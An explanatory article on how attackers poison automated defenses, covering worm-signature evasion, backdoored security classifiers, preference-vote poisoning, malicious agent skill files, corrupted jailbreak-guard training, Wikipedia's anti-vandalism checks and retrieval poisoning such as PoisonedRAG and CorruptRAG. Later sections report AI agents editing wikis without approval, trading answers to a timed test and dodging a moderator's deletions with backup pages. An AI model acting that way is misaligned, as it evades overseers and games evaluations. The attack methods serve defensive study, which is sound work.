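In the mid-2000s, security researchers wanted software to write blocking rules automatically, because worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine, moved too fast for people to respond. One such system, Polygraph, collected copies of a worm and looked for what they had in common. Its simplest kind of rule matched any traffic that contained every string of text shared by all the copies.

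*Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) shows how a worm's author could defeat the rules that Polygraph learns from worm samples. Suppose each copy of the worm contains one string it needs and 400 decoys. Polygraph's rule then requires all 401 strings. The author removes one decoy from the next copies, and the rule no longer matches them. When Polygraph catches one of these copies, it writes a new rule that requires the remaining 400 strings, and the author removes another decoy. Polygraph's samples are all genuine worms, so better labelling would not help.

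The researchers simulated this with a million vulnerable machines. Without decoys, the worm infected 4,990 machines before Polygraph had a working rule. With decoys, it infected 330,000, even though the simulation assumed each new rule reached everyone instantly.

A worm's author who can't tell when a new rule has come out can include each decoy in each copy at random, with probability *p*. After Polygraph has captured *s* copies, about 400 × *p*^*s* decoys will have appeared in all of them, so the rule will include them. A new copy escapes if it lacks at least one of these decoys. With *p* = 0.995 and 200 captured copies, the rule contains about 147 decoys and misses about 52 per cent of new copies.

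Another Polygraph method added up evidence from many strings, as a spam filter does, and resisted these decoys. To defeat it, Newsome and colleagues gave each worm copy some of the strings that occur together in one kind of legitimate request. Polygraph would then treat each string as a sign of the worm, and a legitimate request containing all of them would score higher than the worm. The network's operator would have to block those requests or let the worm through.

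Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, tried to make an automatic rule writer block legitimate traffic directly. Their target, Autograph, treated a machine as suspicious if it tried to connect to many addresses without success, then wrote rules from text that recurred in that machine's later traffic. An attacker could therefore make a brief burst of failed connections and then send ordinary requests for a web page, and Autograph would write rules against those requests.

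Chung and Mok tried this with requests for three pages at the University of Texas, using two machines. They repeated the attack ten times with each group of settings, and at least eight of the ten attempts produced a blocking rule wherever the attack text was long enough for Autograph to use. They had configured Autograph with a list of the text blocks in those requests, which it was never to use in rules. The attack avoided the list by sending fragments of the requests, which Autograph divided into different blocks. Many of the resulting rules would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer. Background traffic on a live network might have made the attack somewhat harder, but the researchers replayed only recorded attack traffic to Autograph.

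Chung and Mok object that checking each new rule against normal traffic takes a lot of memory and time, and that an attacker can get around this defense by targeting pages that don't exist yet. Some of these pages are predictable, since news sites put the date in their web addresses and Microsoft numbered its security bulletins in sequence. A rule against next week's bulletin would match nothing in last week's traffic. Chung and Mok trace the weakness to rule-writing programs that don't check what a piece of text does in an attack, so any text that recurs in suspicious traffic can become a rule.

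### Security classifiers and chatbots

Security teams now use language models to sort alerts, and these models also learn from labelled examples. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, imagine someone releasing an improved version of a public model that has been trained to ignore one user, and a security team downloading it because it scores well on a benchmark.

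Researchers built 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 harmless and 150 malicious, then added 100 malicious alerts about a user called Alice, labelled "benign". They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on most of this data. Both models then dismissed every malicious test alert about Alice. Their overall accuracy was still 82.7 per cent, up from about 18 per cent before training, so a team using either model would have seen a large improvement.

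That score is less impressive than it sounds, because about 85 per cent of the ordinary alerts were harmless and a program that dismissed every alert would have scored about 85 per cent. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how many malicious alerts about other people the poisoned models caught, so it is unclear whether the models dismissed malicious alerts about Alice in particular or missed most attacks. Even after training on correct labels alone, Llama dismissed 20 per cent of the malicious alerts about Alice and Qwen dismissed 71 per cent. The experiment does show that a model can score well on a benchmark and still fail completely on one user.

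There is some evidence that attackers publish harmful models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found about 100 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. However, these models contained ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads the file, and had not been trained to misjudge anything.

Chatbots are easier to attack because companies periodically retrain them on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Users can only vote on a chatbot's answers, not write them, so Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then voted for the false one. The random choice matters because users can't vote for a false statement the model never produces, and voting for one it always produces would change little.

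The researchers retrained a small model, Zephyr-7B, on 2,000 feedback examples, 200 of them poisoned. The false statements were about an invented animal called a wag. On multiple-choice questions, the retrained model chose the false statement 51 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent, and 65 per cent of the time when the attacker's prompt also included a question about wags. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to about 81 per cent. Even with only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time.

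But people seldom ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. When Hillel and colleagues asked open-ended questions about the animal or the news, the model went back to its original answers, even when 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16 per cent of the time. The results for computer code were more worrying, because only 200 poisoned examples led the model to leave out a standard security check in 60 per cent of its programs. The researchers suggest that strengthening a bad tendency the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact.

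With another common training method, the attack's effect was much smaller, at 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent on open ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) similarly finds that one way of falsifying preference votes worked much better under some conditions than others. Neither study tested a commercial chatbot, whose owner may limit or filter votes. A limit on votes per user would at least force an attacker to spread a few hundred votes over many accounts.

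### Tampering with shared rule files

An attacker who can edit a rule directly does not need to mislead a program that learns. To change Sigma's log-detection rules, he would first have to get past the project's informal review. YARA rules, which recognise malware by patterns in a file, come from many separate collections, and each owner decides what to accept. An attacker could plant an exclusion or make a pattern so broad that it matches ordinary files. The broad pattern would give analysts many false alarms or, where a tool acts on matches automatically, cause it to quarantine harmless software. With daily updates like Security Onion's, a bad change could reach users within about a day of approval.

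Nobody seems to have publicly reported sabotage of a shared Sigma or YARA rule, though sabotage could look like routine tuning. Users can also tamper with their own copies of shared rules and submit the resulting reports, so CrowdSec refuses reports from modified rules.

Instruction files for AI coding agents have a much worse record. Many software projects contain a text file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells an agent how to write code for the project. Changes to this file normally get the same review as the project's code. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) shows that a tampered file can make an agent name software packages that don't exist. An attacker could then register one of those names and supply the package. These files are often long, so a reviewer may overlook a malicious line, but the length also makes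 the agent less likely to follow that line.

Developers can also install "skills", files of instructions that teach an agent a new task. Anyone can upload one to a public registry, and an attacker needs to know only the standard format, according to *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026). A malicious skill can make an agent leak passwords, put hidden weaknesses into code or send data to the attacker. *SkillGate* (2026) points out that existing scanners look for dangerous code and miss instructions in plain English. Checking that a file is unchanged since its author published it doesn't help if the author is the attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that where agents install community skills automatically, one malicious skill can reach all of them.

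Several groups have found such skills in public registries. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a 2026 study that checked 98,380 skills from two registries with automatic tests and expert review. The study confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630, and the registries removed them all. A single actor who imitated known brands was responsible for 54.1 per cent of the malicious skills. Other sources give higher counts. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites a report of 341 malicious skills by the security firm Koi Research, and SkillGate mentions a reported 1,184 in February 2026. The counts may overlap and probably use different definitions, so adding them would be a mistake.

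AI companies gather shared collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. They use these examples to automatically train a guard model that blocks similar prompts. In a method called Rapid Response, a language model writes several variations of each new jailbreak so that the guard model can learn from a few examples. Anthropic's safeguards use this method.

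Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, found that attackers can exploit the step that writes the variations to corrupt the guard's training data. The researchers submitted working jailbreaks that also contained hidden instructions for the model writing the variations. That model then produced harmless text, which entered the training data as examples of attacks. Eighteen such submissions were enough to poison about 1 per cent of the 6,000 training examples.

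One version of the attack made the guard block every multiple-choice question in the test, and another blocked 98 per cent of questions about professional law. A third blocked 95 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned ChatGPT, but less than 12 per cent of those that mentioned its competitors Claude and Gemini. A related attack taught the guard to treat a chosen subject, such as Harry Potter, as a sign of safety, and the guard then missed up to 96 per cent of jailbreaks that mentioned that subject. Huang and colleagues used Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the guard and Google's Gemini to write the variations. They did not attack Anthropic's system.

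Reading the generated variations might have stopped this attack. About 60 of the 3,000 were harmless text, so someone who read 100 variations at random would have had more than an 80% chance of finding at least one harmless one. Checking the submissions would not have helped, because each one was a working jailbreak.

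## How Wikipedia handles vandalism, disguised interests and automated edits

Wikipedia has the same basic problem as a spam filter or a rule repository, because anyone can contribute and some contributors want to mislead. Its checks are easier to study because most happen in public, where anyone can read an edit, see which account made it and compare the page before and after. Volunteers write the rules and do most of the checking, while the Wikimedia Foundation, a Californian non-profit, runs the servers. People made about 4.5 million edits a month to the English edition in 2025, according to *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker.

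### From a new sentence to a blocked account

Suppose somebody without an account adds a sentence to the article about a small software company, claiming that its product steals passwords.

Before Wikipedia saves the sentence, edit filters check it against conditions that volunteers have written. A filter can record an edit, tag it for reviewers, warn its author or refuse to save it. Filters work best against edits that are easy to describe, such as a new account deleting most of a page. English Wikipedia added a filter for probable AI-written text in December 2025, and another in September 2026 for citations that probably came from a chatbot. The sentence about passwords would probably not trigger any filter.

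Page protection could also stop it. Administrators, who are experienced volunteers with extra powers, can restrict editing of an article to accounts that are at least four days old and have made ten edits. They mostly do this after an article has been attacked, so a small company's article is unlikely to be protected. On some pages, the site instead saves newcomers' edits but shows readers the previous version until a reviewer accepts the change. German Wikipedia does this for nearly all its articles and English Wikipedia only for selected ones.

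If the article isn't protected and the edit isn't held for review, the sentence appears immediately. A program called ClueBot NG then scores the edit and may undo ("revert") it. If the bot leaves it alone, volunteer patrollers may find it in the list of recent changes, where they often start with the most suspicious, or other editors may see it on their watchlists of articles they care about. Either can revert the edit in a few seconds. Anyone who keeps restoring the sentence gets warnings, and eventually an administrator blocks the account or IP address.

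Wikipedia therefore checks most edits mainly after publication. This is reasonable for an encyclopedia because a false sentence usually does little harm in a few minutes.

### How the software scores an edit

ClueBot NG has worked on English Wikipedia since 2010. Like the small spam filter in the previous section, it counts how often each word appears in good and bad examples, in this case edits that people have labelled as constructive or as vandalism. It does the same for pairs of words. A neural network combines these results with other statistics about the edit to produce a score between 0 and 1. The network has about 300 inputs, according to *This machine kills trolls*, a profile of the bot.

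The bot reverts an edit if the score is above a threshold. Its maintainers set a limit on the share of constructive edits it may revert by mistake, then calculate the threshold from a separate set of edits that people have reviewed. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), one of them gave the limit as 0.25 per cent and called this acceptable in exchange for removing over half of all vandalism. The maintainers later lowered the limit. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot's own page, gives it as 0.1 per cent, at which the bot catches about 40 per cent of vandalism.

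Suppose 100,000 edits include 5,000 acts of vandalism. With the old limit, the bot would revert about 2,750 acts of vandalism and 238 good edits. With the new limit, it would revert 2,000 acts of vandalism and 95 good edits. The stricter limit saves about 140 good edits but leaves 750 more acts of vandalism for people to find. English Wikipedia's articles received about 700,000 edits in the last week of January 2026, excluding bot edits and new pages, so the new limit of 0.1 per cent would have allowed up to 700 wrong reverts that week.

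The real number is probably lower, because the bot applies several exemptions after scoring. It spares users on a list of trusted accounts, and users who have made many edits and received few warnings. It also normally reverts the same user on the same page only once a day. These exemptions protect honest editors from mistaken or repeated reverts, but they also let an attacker get past the bot by using an established account with few warnings or, with a new account, often by making the edit again.

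The 40 per cent figure is also old. ClueBot NG's maintainers were already giving it in January 2016, well before vandals could use chatbots to write fluent text, and nobody seems to have published a newer measurement.

More recently, Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, tested a different kind of model, one that predicts whether somebody will revert an edit. They trained it on edits from the first half of 2022 in 47 languages. Language models first score the page's title and the text that the edit added, removed or changed. A second program combines those scores with the size of the edit, the kinds of things it changed and the language. Some versions also use information about the editor, which the researchers kept separate because it can make a model unfair to newcomers. They found their system more accurate than the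 one Wikipedia was using and less biased against certain groups of contributors.

These models learn from what editors reverted in the past, so a false but plausible edit that survived counts as an example of a good one, much as an unreported spam message would in a mail filter. The researchers did exclude edit wars, because when people repeatedly undo each other's work, a revert may remove the honest version.

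The Foundation uses such models in Automoderator, a tool that automatically reverts edits to articles. Each Wikipedia edition decides whether to adopt it and sets its own threshold, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. In early 2026, staff compared Automoderator with the existing bot on Simple English Wikipedia, an edition in basic English. They used 4,508 edits from one week in January and a threshold they expected to give an error rate of about 1 per cent.

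The existing bot had reverted about 32 of those edits. Automoderator would have reverted about 580, including 28 of the same ones. But all the people and bots on the site had reverted only 509 in total. Even if Automoderator had found every one of those, more than 70 of its reverts, or about one in eight, would have removed edits that nobody had reverted. A staff member concluded that the threshold, which the team had worked out on Indonesian Wikipedia, probably didn't suit Simple English.

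Staff also estimated how often the existing bots were wrong, by counting the reverts that someone other than the original author later undid. This method misses mistakes that nobody noticed. The figure was 6.2 per cent of the bots' reverts on Simple English Wikipedia (about two of 32) and 1.7 per cent on Romanian Wikipedia. ClueBot NG's 0.1 per cent is not comparable, because it is a share of all good edits.

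A tool can make far more errors and still be useful if a person makes the final decision. In a 2025 analysis for German Wikipedia on Wikimedia Phabricator, staff looked for the score that would flag 15 per cent of good edits, and arrived at 0.56. Automatically reverting that many good edits would be very harmful, but a patroller can skip a wrongly flagged edit with little effort.

The openness of these systems also helps attackers. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which presents a detector for Wikidata, the Foundation's database of facts, warns that its public code and data could help people design edits that evade it. ClueBot NG publishes its score for each edit on a public channel, so a vandal could try different wordings on little-watched pages and see how each one scores.

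### Plausible edits and hidden clients

Automatic checks work best on crude vandalism. ClueBot NG usually takes less than a second to check an edit that it leaves alone. Reverts usually take less than ten seconds, but can take longer when the site is slow to respond. An insult added to an article may therefore be removed before anyone reads it.

A company that wants a lawsuit removed from its article can write politely, cite a newspaper and describe the change as an update. Such an edit has few features that a scoring program would flag. A person would have to check whether the newspaper supports the new text, which takes much longer than recognizing an insult.

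AI-written text causes the same difficulty without any bad intent. Wiki Education, an organisation that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia, ran a detector over 3,078 new articles from its programmes. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the detector flagged 178 of them, about 6 per cent, as containing AI-written text. Wiki Education warns that the sources cited in such text often don't support its sentences. A patroller who checks only that a citation exists would let it through.

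Since 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use have required paid editors to disclose who is paying them. Many comply, but those who don't can use several accounts to make their edits look like the work of unrelated volunteers.

In August 2015, administrators blocked 381 accounts in a case named Orangemoody after the first account investigators identified. The people behind the accounts wrote promotional articles about businesses and artists. They looked for drafts that Wikipedia's reviewers had rejected, offered to publish them if the subjects paid a fee, and later demanded monthly payments to protect the articles from deletion. Volunteers spent weeks linking the accounts through editing habits and through technical records that only a few trusted editors can see. The accounts they examined had been active since late April, and the Wikimedia Foundation thought the scheme was probably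 older. Editors deleted 210 articles, some of which may have been online for four months or more.

A campaign that came to light in 2025 lasted much longer, roughly ten years. Grnrchst, a volunteer editor, investigated why a little-known American composer had articles in 335 languages, more than any other subject. The resulting report, *The article in the most languages* (2025), traced the articles to about 200 accounts and many proxy addresses, which hide where a user is connecting from. Within about a month, editors had cut the number of articles to 20. Somebody clearly coordinated the campaign, but the report doesn't show that anyone paid for it.

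Each of those 335 Wikipedias had received only one short article about a real person, so its volunteers had little reason to be suspicious. The pattern was obvious only to someone who compared them all. In both cases, people found the campaign by examining how the accounts were related, long after each edit had passed its own check.

Nobody knows how many such campaigns remain undiscovered. There is also little research on how volunteers deal with editors who have a stake in the subject. In *Editorial governance under pressure*, Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) examined edits to American politicians' pages around the 2024 election and noted that few studies have looked at Wikipedia's volunteer governance in politically sensitive periods.

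### An edit timed for the next copy

Vandalism that stays up for only a few minutes can still have a lasting effect if somebody copies the page in that time. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes complete copies of Wikipedia on a schedule, and AI developers train models on them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this.

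The program that makes the copy works through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a particular article and insert false text shortly before then. A patroller may soon revert the edit in the live article, but anyone who downloads the copy still gets the false text.

Precise timing makes a large difference. Suppose patrollers revert half of a given kind of edit within 30 minutes, and half of the rest in each 30 minutes after that. An attacker who knows only the day of the copy would have to edit at the start of that day, and his text would have about a 3 per cent chance of still being there at a random moment that day. If he can predict the time to within 15 minutes either way, he edits 15 minutes before the predicted time, so the copy is made at most half an hour after his edit and his chance rises to about 72 per cent. If ClueBot NG catches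 the edit, his chance is close to zero in both cases. The attack therefore works best with edits that look good enough to get past the bot, even if they wouldn't fool a person for long.

Carlini and colleagues used records of past copies and reverts to estimate that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles in this way if nothing else stopped him. They did not plant any edits. That share was more than 400,000 articles at the time, and an attacker who tried to edit that many in about a day would surely have set off filters and alarmed administrators. Targeting a single article would be much easier, as long as no patroller was watching it closely.

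The researchers suggested copying articles in a random order, or waiting before publishing a copy so that editors' reverts could be applied to it. The only drawback of waiting is that the copy is somewhat less current, which hardly matters to somebody who will spend months training a model.

The 6.5 per cent figure depends on the copying schedule and the speed of reverts at the time of measurement, so it is a poor guide to the risk in 2026. The Foundation now also sells some AI companies direct access to its data, and chatbots and agents fetch live pages while answering. A system that reads live pages can pick up a false edit at any moment, so the attacker doesn't need to know the copying schedule, but the system will normally get the corrected page next time. A model trained on a bad copy may keep the error until its developer trains a new one.

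### Automated contributors in 2026

Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, as long as the operator discloses the bot and the community approves it. AI agents can now write and edit articles without anyone seeking that approval.

On March 20, 2026, volunteers on English Wikipedia adopted a rule against AI-written articles. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), the rule prohibits "the use of LLMs [large language models] to generate or rewrite article content". The two exceptions are that editors may use a model to suggest corrections to their own writing, as long as it adds no content of its own, and to help with translation.

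By then, administrators had already blocked one AI agent, TomWikiAssist, for running bot scripts without approval. Bryan Jacobs, the technology chief of a financial company, had deployed it because he thought important material was missing from Wikipedia. According to the agent's blog, it chose which articles to edit and made changes without human approval. It had been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it in early March, although its name suggested that it was an AI assistant. Its edits were accurate and had citations, according to the blog, which may be why they attracted so little attention.

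One editor posted a string of text meant to stop any agent running on Anthropic's model Claude. It didn't work, which suggests that such strings are a poor substitute for blocking an agent's account. The agent then published a warning about the string on a social network for AI agents. Jacobs later said he might have suggested that the agent write about its experience, so the episode is weak evidence of what agents do unprompted.

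English Wikipedia has since tried to catch AI text earlier. From September 24, 2026, its editing page has warned people who paste text containing hidden traces left by the major chatbots, and the other language editions got the same feature two weeks later. This should help people who don't know the rule, but anyone who wants to evade it can remove the traces first.

On October 5, 2026, Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, reported a different kind of automated activity in a statement on the Foundation's website. Her team had read reports of OpenAI's agents misusing other websites, so it checked the Foundation's own. It found edits by agents that it believes OpenAI operated, none of which had the community's approval.

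Almost all the edits were tests in "sandboxes", pages where people practise editing. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation as saying that none were on pages that general readers see. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation thinks the agents wanted to use the tool to fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried to fetch data from other sites through a note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts, but failed. The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, or that agents had used its sites to coordinate.

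Some headlines were less precise. The headline of *Wikimedia Foundation*, Greig's (2026) report for The Record, mentions attempts to edit pages, which a reader could easily take to mean encyclopedia articles. Greig also links to the Foundation's published list of edits, so anyone can check what the agents changed.

The heavier burden came from agents reading the sites. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's query service, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Deckelmann also complained about the effort needed to investigate the activity and identify who was responsible.

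The Foundation has good reason to be cautious about who was responsible, because a program can be set to give any company's name. In 2025 one of the Foundation's engineers, Giuseppe Lavagetto, described an "impersonators problem" in a presentation quoted by The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. Most traffic labelled as coming from the crawlers of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic actually came from other cloud providers. OpenAI did not respond to The Record's request for comment.

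OpenAI has acknowledged a more serious incident on a small wiki outside the Foundation's control, but only after Reuters revealed it (Fortune, 2026). Agents used DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, as a message board to trade answers to a timed test. According to a timeline by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the agents began posting on May 24, and a human moderator noticed and cleaned up on June 2. The agents then made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so on June 19 agents started making backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ.

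No single volunteer could review thirteen thousand edits a week, which is about 77 an hour, day and night. English Wikipedia has far more patrollers and software to help them, but most wikis are more like the German one. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Much of this activity is still unconfirmed, and most of the finds are a handful of posts.

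These agents show that software can make thousands of edits and adapt to a moderator's habits within days. None of them seems to have been trying to mislead Wikipedia's readers, but somebody who wanted to could use the same abilities.

### Which checks would work for a threat feed

Reviewers of a threat feed have much less to examine than Wikipedia's reviewers do. Any reader can compare the text of a Wikipedia edit with its source, whereas a threat report may contain an IP address, a category and a line from a log that only the reporter has. Threat feeds also usually have fewer reviewers, and the consequences come faster, because a filter may start blocking a listed domain as soon as it gets the update. The people affected may not know which list caused the block.

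Of all Wikipedia's practices, publishing first and checking later is the one a feed should be most reluctant to copy. ClueBot NG can completely restore an article within seconds, but deleting a false entry from a feed doesn't help a customer who has already failed to reach a shop, and a tool that downloaded the entry last night will keep using it until it updates tomorrow. The timing attack would also work on a feed. If many tools fetch a list at midnight, an attacker can file a false report at 11:50 p.m., and even a quick correction will come too late for those tools.

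Wikipedia's checks before publication suit a feed better. An edit filter for reports could refuse an accusation without the required evidence, as AbuseIPDB already does when a connection was never completed. It could also check each accusation against an allowlist, a list of things that must not be blocked even if reported. Holding edits for review may be the most useful idea. A feed could publish most reports immediately but hold those against a hospital, or a domain with years of ordinary traffic, until a second person has reviewed them. This would delay some true warnings, since criminals do break into hospitals' websites, but it would affect only the small share of entries where a false accusation would do the most damage.

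Automatic scoring would transfer less well. A model for reports would have little text to judge, so it would rely heavily on the reporter's history, which an attacker can build up in advance. But feeds could set their thresholds as ClueBot NG's maintainers do, by first deciding how many harmless items they are willing to block and then measuring the result on cases people have checked. The trial on Simple English Wikipedia suggests that each feed would need its own measurements. A threshold that works for spam addresses could do badly on domains that control malware.

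Patrolling would be the hardest of Wikipedia's defenses to reproduce, because few people have a reason to read a list of addresses. The owners of those addresses do, and they could watch their own entries, as Wikipedia editors watch pages, if the feed notified them of each new report. But this would also warn criminals that someone had spotted their servers. A feed could therefore limit the notices to domains with a long and ordinary history, whose owners are more likely to be victims of a break-in or a false report than attackers.

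Operators could also look for campaigns across several lists, as Grnrchst did across 335 Wikipedias. If twenty new accounts each accuse the same small company on a different list, each list's operator may see nothing unusual. To see the connection, the operators would have to record who reported what and let each other search those records, and many lists don't even pass on where an entry came from.

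## How false documents reach an AI system that retrieves its evidence

An AI assistant that retrieves its evidence has no equivalent of Wikipedia's patrollers, who review new edits. When someone asks it a question, a search program picks a few passages from the retrieval corpus based on how closely they resemble the question. Anyone who can get a document into the corpus can compete to have its passages picked.

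### From a question to an answer

Before any question arrives, the system cuts its documents into passages, and a model called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The encoder has learned to give similar vectors to texts about similar things. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system keeps the *k* passages whose vectors are nearest to the question's. Researchers often set *k* to five.

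A common measure of nearness is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds up the results. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each vector has only two numbers, and a question about which group uses a certain piece of malware has the vector (0.8, 0.6). A security company's report on the malware, at (0.9, 0.4), scores

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96.

A forum post that mentions the malware in passing, at (0.5, 0.8), scores 0.88. An article about printer faults, at (0.1, 0.9), scores 0.62. If *k* is two, the search returns the report and the forum post. If somebody then adds a false report at (0.8, 0.5), it scores 0.94 and replaces the forum post in the results.

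The language model then receives the question with the chosen passages and writes an answer from them. Neither step checks whether a passage is true. By default, the search also ignores who wrote the passage.

### Two conditions for a false passage

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the study that started most of this research, describes two conditions for a false passage to succeed. The search has to return it, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it.

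A passage that meets only one condition rarely works. The researchers tried a passage that only repeated the question. The search returned it every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer to 3 per cent of the questions. They also tried a string of text that a program had tuned to steer the model. The search never returned it, and the attack succeeded on 2 per cent of the questions.

Passages written to meet both conditions did far better. The researchers used three standard question sets, each with its own collection of passages. Natural Questions and HotpotQA have 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages from Wikipedia, and MS MARCO has 8.8 million from the web. From each set they took 100 questions with short factual answers, chose a wrong answer to each, and added five false passages per question. The attacker could not see the corpus or use the search program. With Google's PaLM 2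 as the language model, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97 per cent of the questions from Natural Questions, 99 per cent from HotpotQA and 91 per cent from MS MARCO.

The size of the corpus gave little protection, because the model receives only the nearest five passages. On Natural Questions, about 96 per cent of the passages it received were false. The model usually received no genuine evidence, so the experiment provides little evidence of what a model does when true and false passages disagree.

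### One document instead of five

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at 50 ordinary questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the five retrieved passages were relevant, so five false passages would easily outnumber the relevant ones. When the researchers limited the PoisonedRAG attack to one false passage per question, its success rate on Natural Questions fell to between 52 and 69 per cent, depending on the language model.

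Their own attack, CorruptRAG, also uses one passage, but that passage presents the true answer as out of date. Across the same three sets of questions and four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, it succeeded 84 to 98 per cent of the time. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference, so the models' answers evidently didn't depend on how many passages supported each one. A passage that claims to correct the others can lead a model to disregard them.

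A CorruptRAG passage contains a false claim but no command, which makes it hard to filter. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to pick out suspicious passages. It caught 95 per cent of the passages that told the model what to answer but only 10 per cent of CorruptRAG's, and it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of genuine passages. The attacker also doesn't need to guess a question's exact wording. When the researchers rephrased the questions before searching, the attack's success rate on the Natural Questions dataset fell only from 97 to 91 per cent.

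*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) went further by adding an invented backstory to the false correction. Its passages describe what people used to believe, recount made-up events that overturned that belief, and say that several authorities now agree. One example says that cast lists credited Greg Wise as Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, but that newly catalogued studio contracts gave the part to Hugh Grant.

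They tested ToxicRAG on four small open models, two versions of Llama and two of Qwen, again with 100 questions from each set and one false passage per question. It succeeded 86 to 91 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, 74 to 80 per cent on HotpotQA and 61 to 63 per cent on MS MARCO. These rates equalled or beat those of every earlier attack they tried. On Natural Questions, ToxicRAG's false passage came first in the search results for 47 per cent of the questions, compared with 90 per cent for PoisonedRAG's. ToxicRAG still changed more than twice as many answers as PoisonedRAG with three of the four models, and almost twice as many with the fourth. Once a passage was among the five retrieved, its wording seems to have mattered more than its rank.

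But the first two figures come from tiny collections. For Natural Questions, the researchers kept only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 false ones, so nearly half the collection was false. MS MARCO was a harder test, with 9,139 genuine passages, and the search returned a false passage for only 66 per cent of the questions. Since the models gave the false answer to 61 to 63 per cent of the questions, they must have done so almost every time the search returned a false passage. Each result comes from a single run, and larger models might repeat false passages less often.

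### Systems that mine threat reports from text

Security teams also gather threat reports from social media, blogs and forums, and use classifiers to select which texts analysts should read. *False Alarms, Real Damage* tested such classifiers with machine-written text. The texts it used could end up in the collections that a security assistant searches, although the paper did not test retrieval.

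The researchers started with 31,281 Twitter posts, of which 11,074 were about security. They had GPT-4o rewrite each security post to still look like a threat report but no longer describe any threat. For example, a notice about a flaw that lets intruders run code remotely might become a notice about a "remote configuration" upgrade with a similar reference number. Three analysts then discarded the 1,340 texts that didn't resemble security writing.

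A classifier built for security posts accepted 97 per cent of the remaining 9,734 as security-related. GPT-4o, acting as a classifier, accepted 75 per cent of texts it had written, and GPT-5 mini accepted 68 per cent. Results were similar on a second collection, made from longer threat reports.

The 97 per cent figure somewhat overstates the danger, because the researchers had revised their instructions to GPT-4o until the texts fooled this particular classifier, and the analysts had removed the weakest texts. As a share of all 11,074 texts, the figure is 85 per cent. The classifier was designed to recognise whether a text was about security, so even a perfect one would let through a false security report about a real product.

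For the flooding test, the researchers made ten paraphrases of each real security post and produced another 23,547 posts by swapping the names of products, organisations and types of attack. The security classifier accepted 88 per cent of the paraphrases and 82 per cent of the posts with swapped names. Together with the earlier fakes, that makes about 126,500 accepted texts, or more than 11 for every genuine post. The researchers did not measure how analysts would cope with that many texts.

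Many systems retrain their classifier on texts that analysts have confirmed, so the researchers then tested poisoning by adding the 9,402 accepted fakes to the training data in seven rounds, labelled as security-related. The classifier still found 93 per cent of real security posts after the first 500 fakes and 90 per cent after 4,500, but only 49 per cent after all 9,402. An attacker would need patience, because nearly half of the examples labelled as security posts were false by the end, and analysts would have had to approve every fake.

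This experiment doesn't show whether people can spot machine-written false reports, because the analysts knew that every text was fake and judged only whether it looked like security writing. They kept 88 per cent, which shows that the style was convincing. An analyst who didn't know the texts were fake might be easier to fool, or might look up the reference number and find nothing.

Real incidents suggest that people often check claims late. *False Alarms, Real Damage* reports that criminals on web forums have repeatedly announced large data breaches that were invented or consisted of old stolen data. News outlets and threat feeds often repeated the claims before anyone had verified them. The criminals didn't need a language model to spread these stories, because their audience wanted the news quickly.

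### Why a new threat is the worst case

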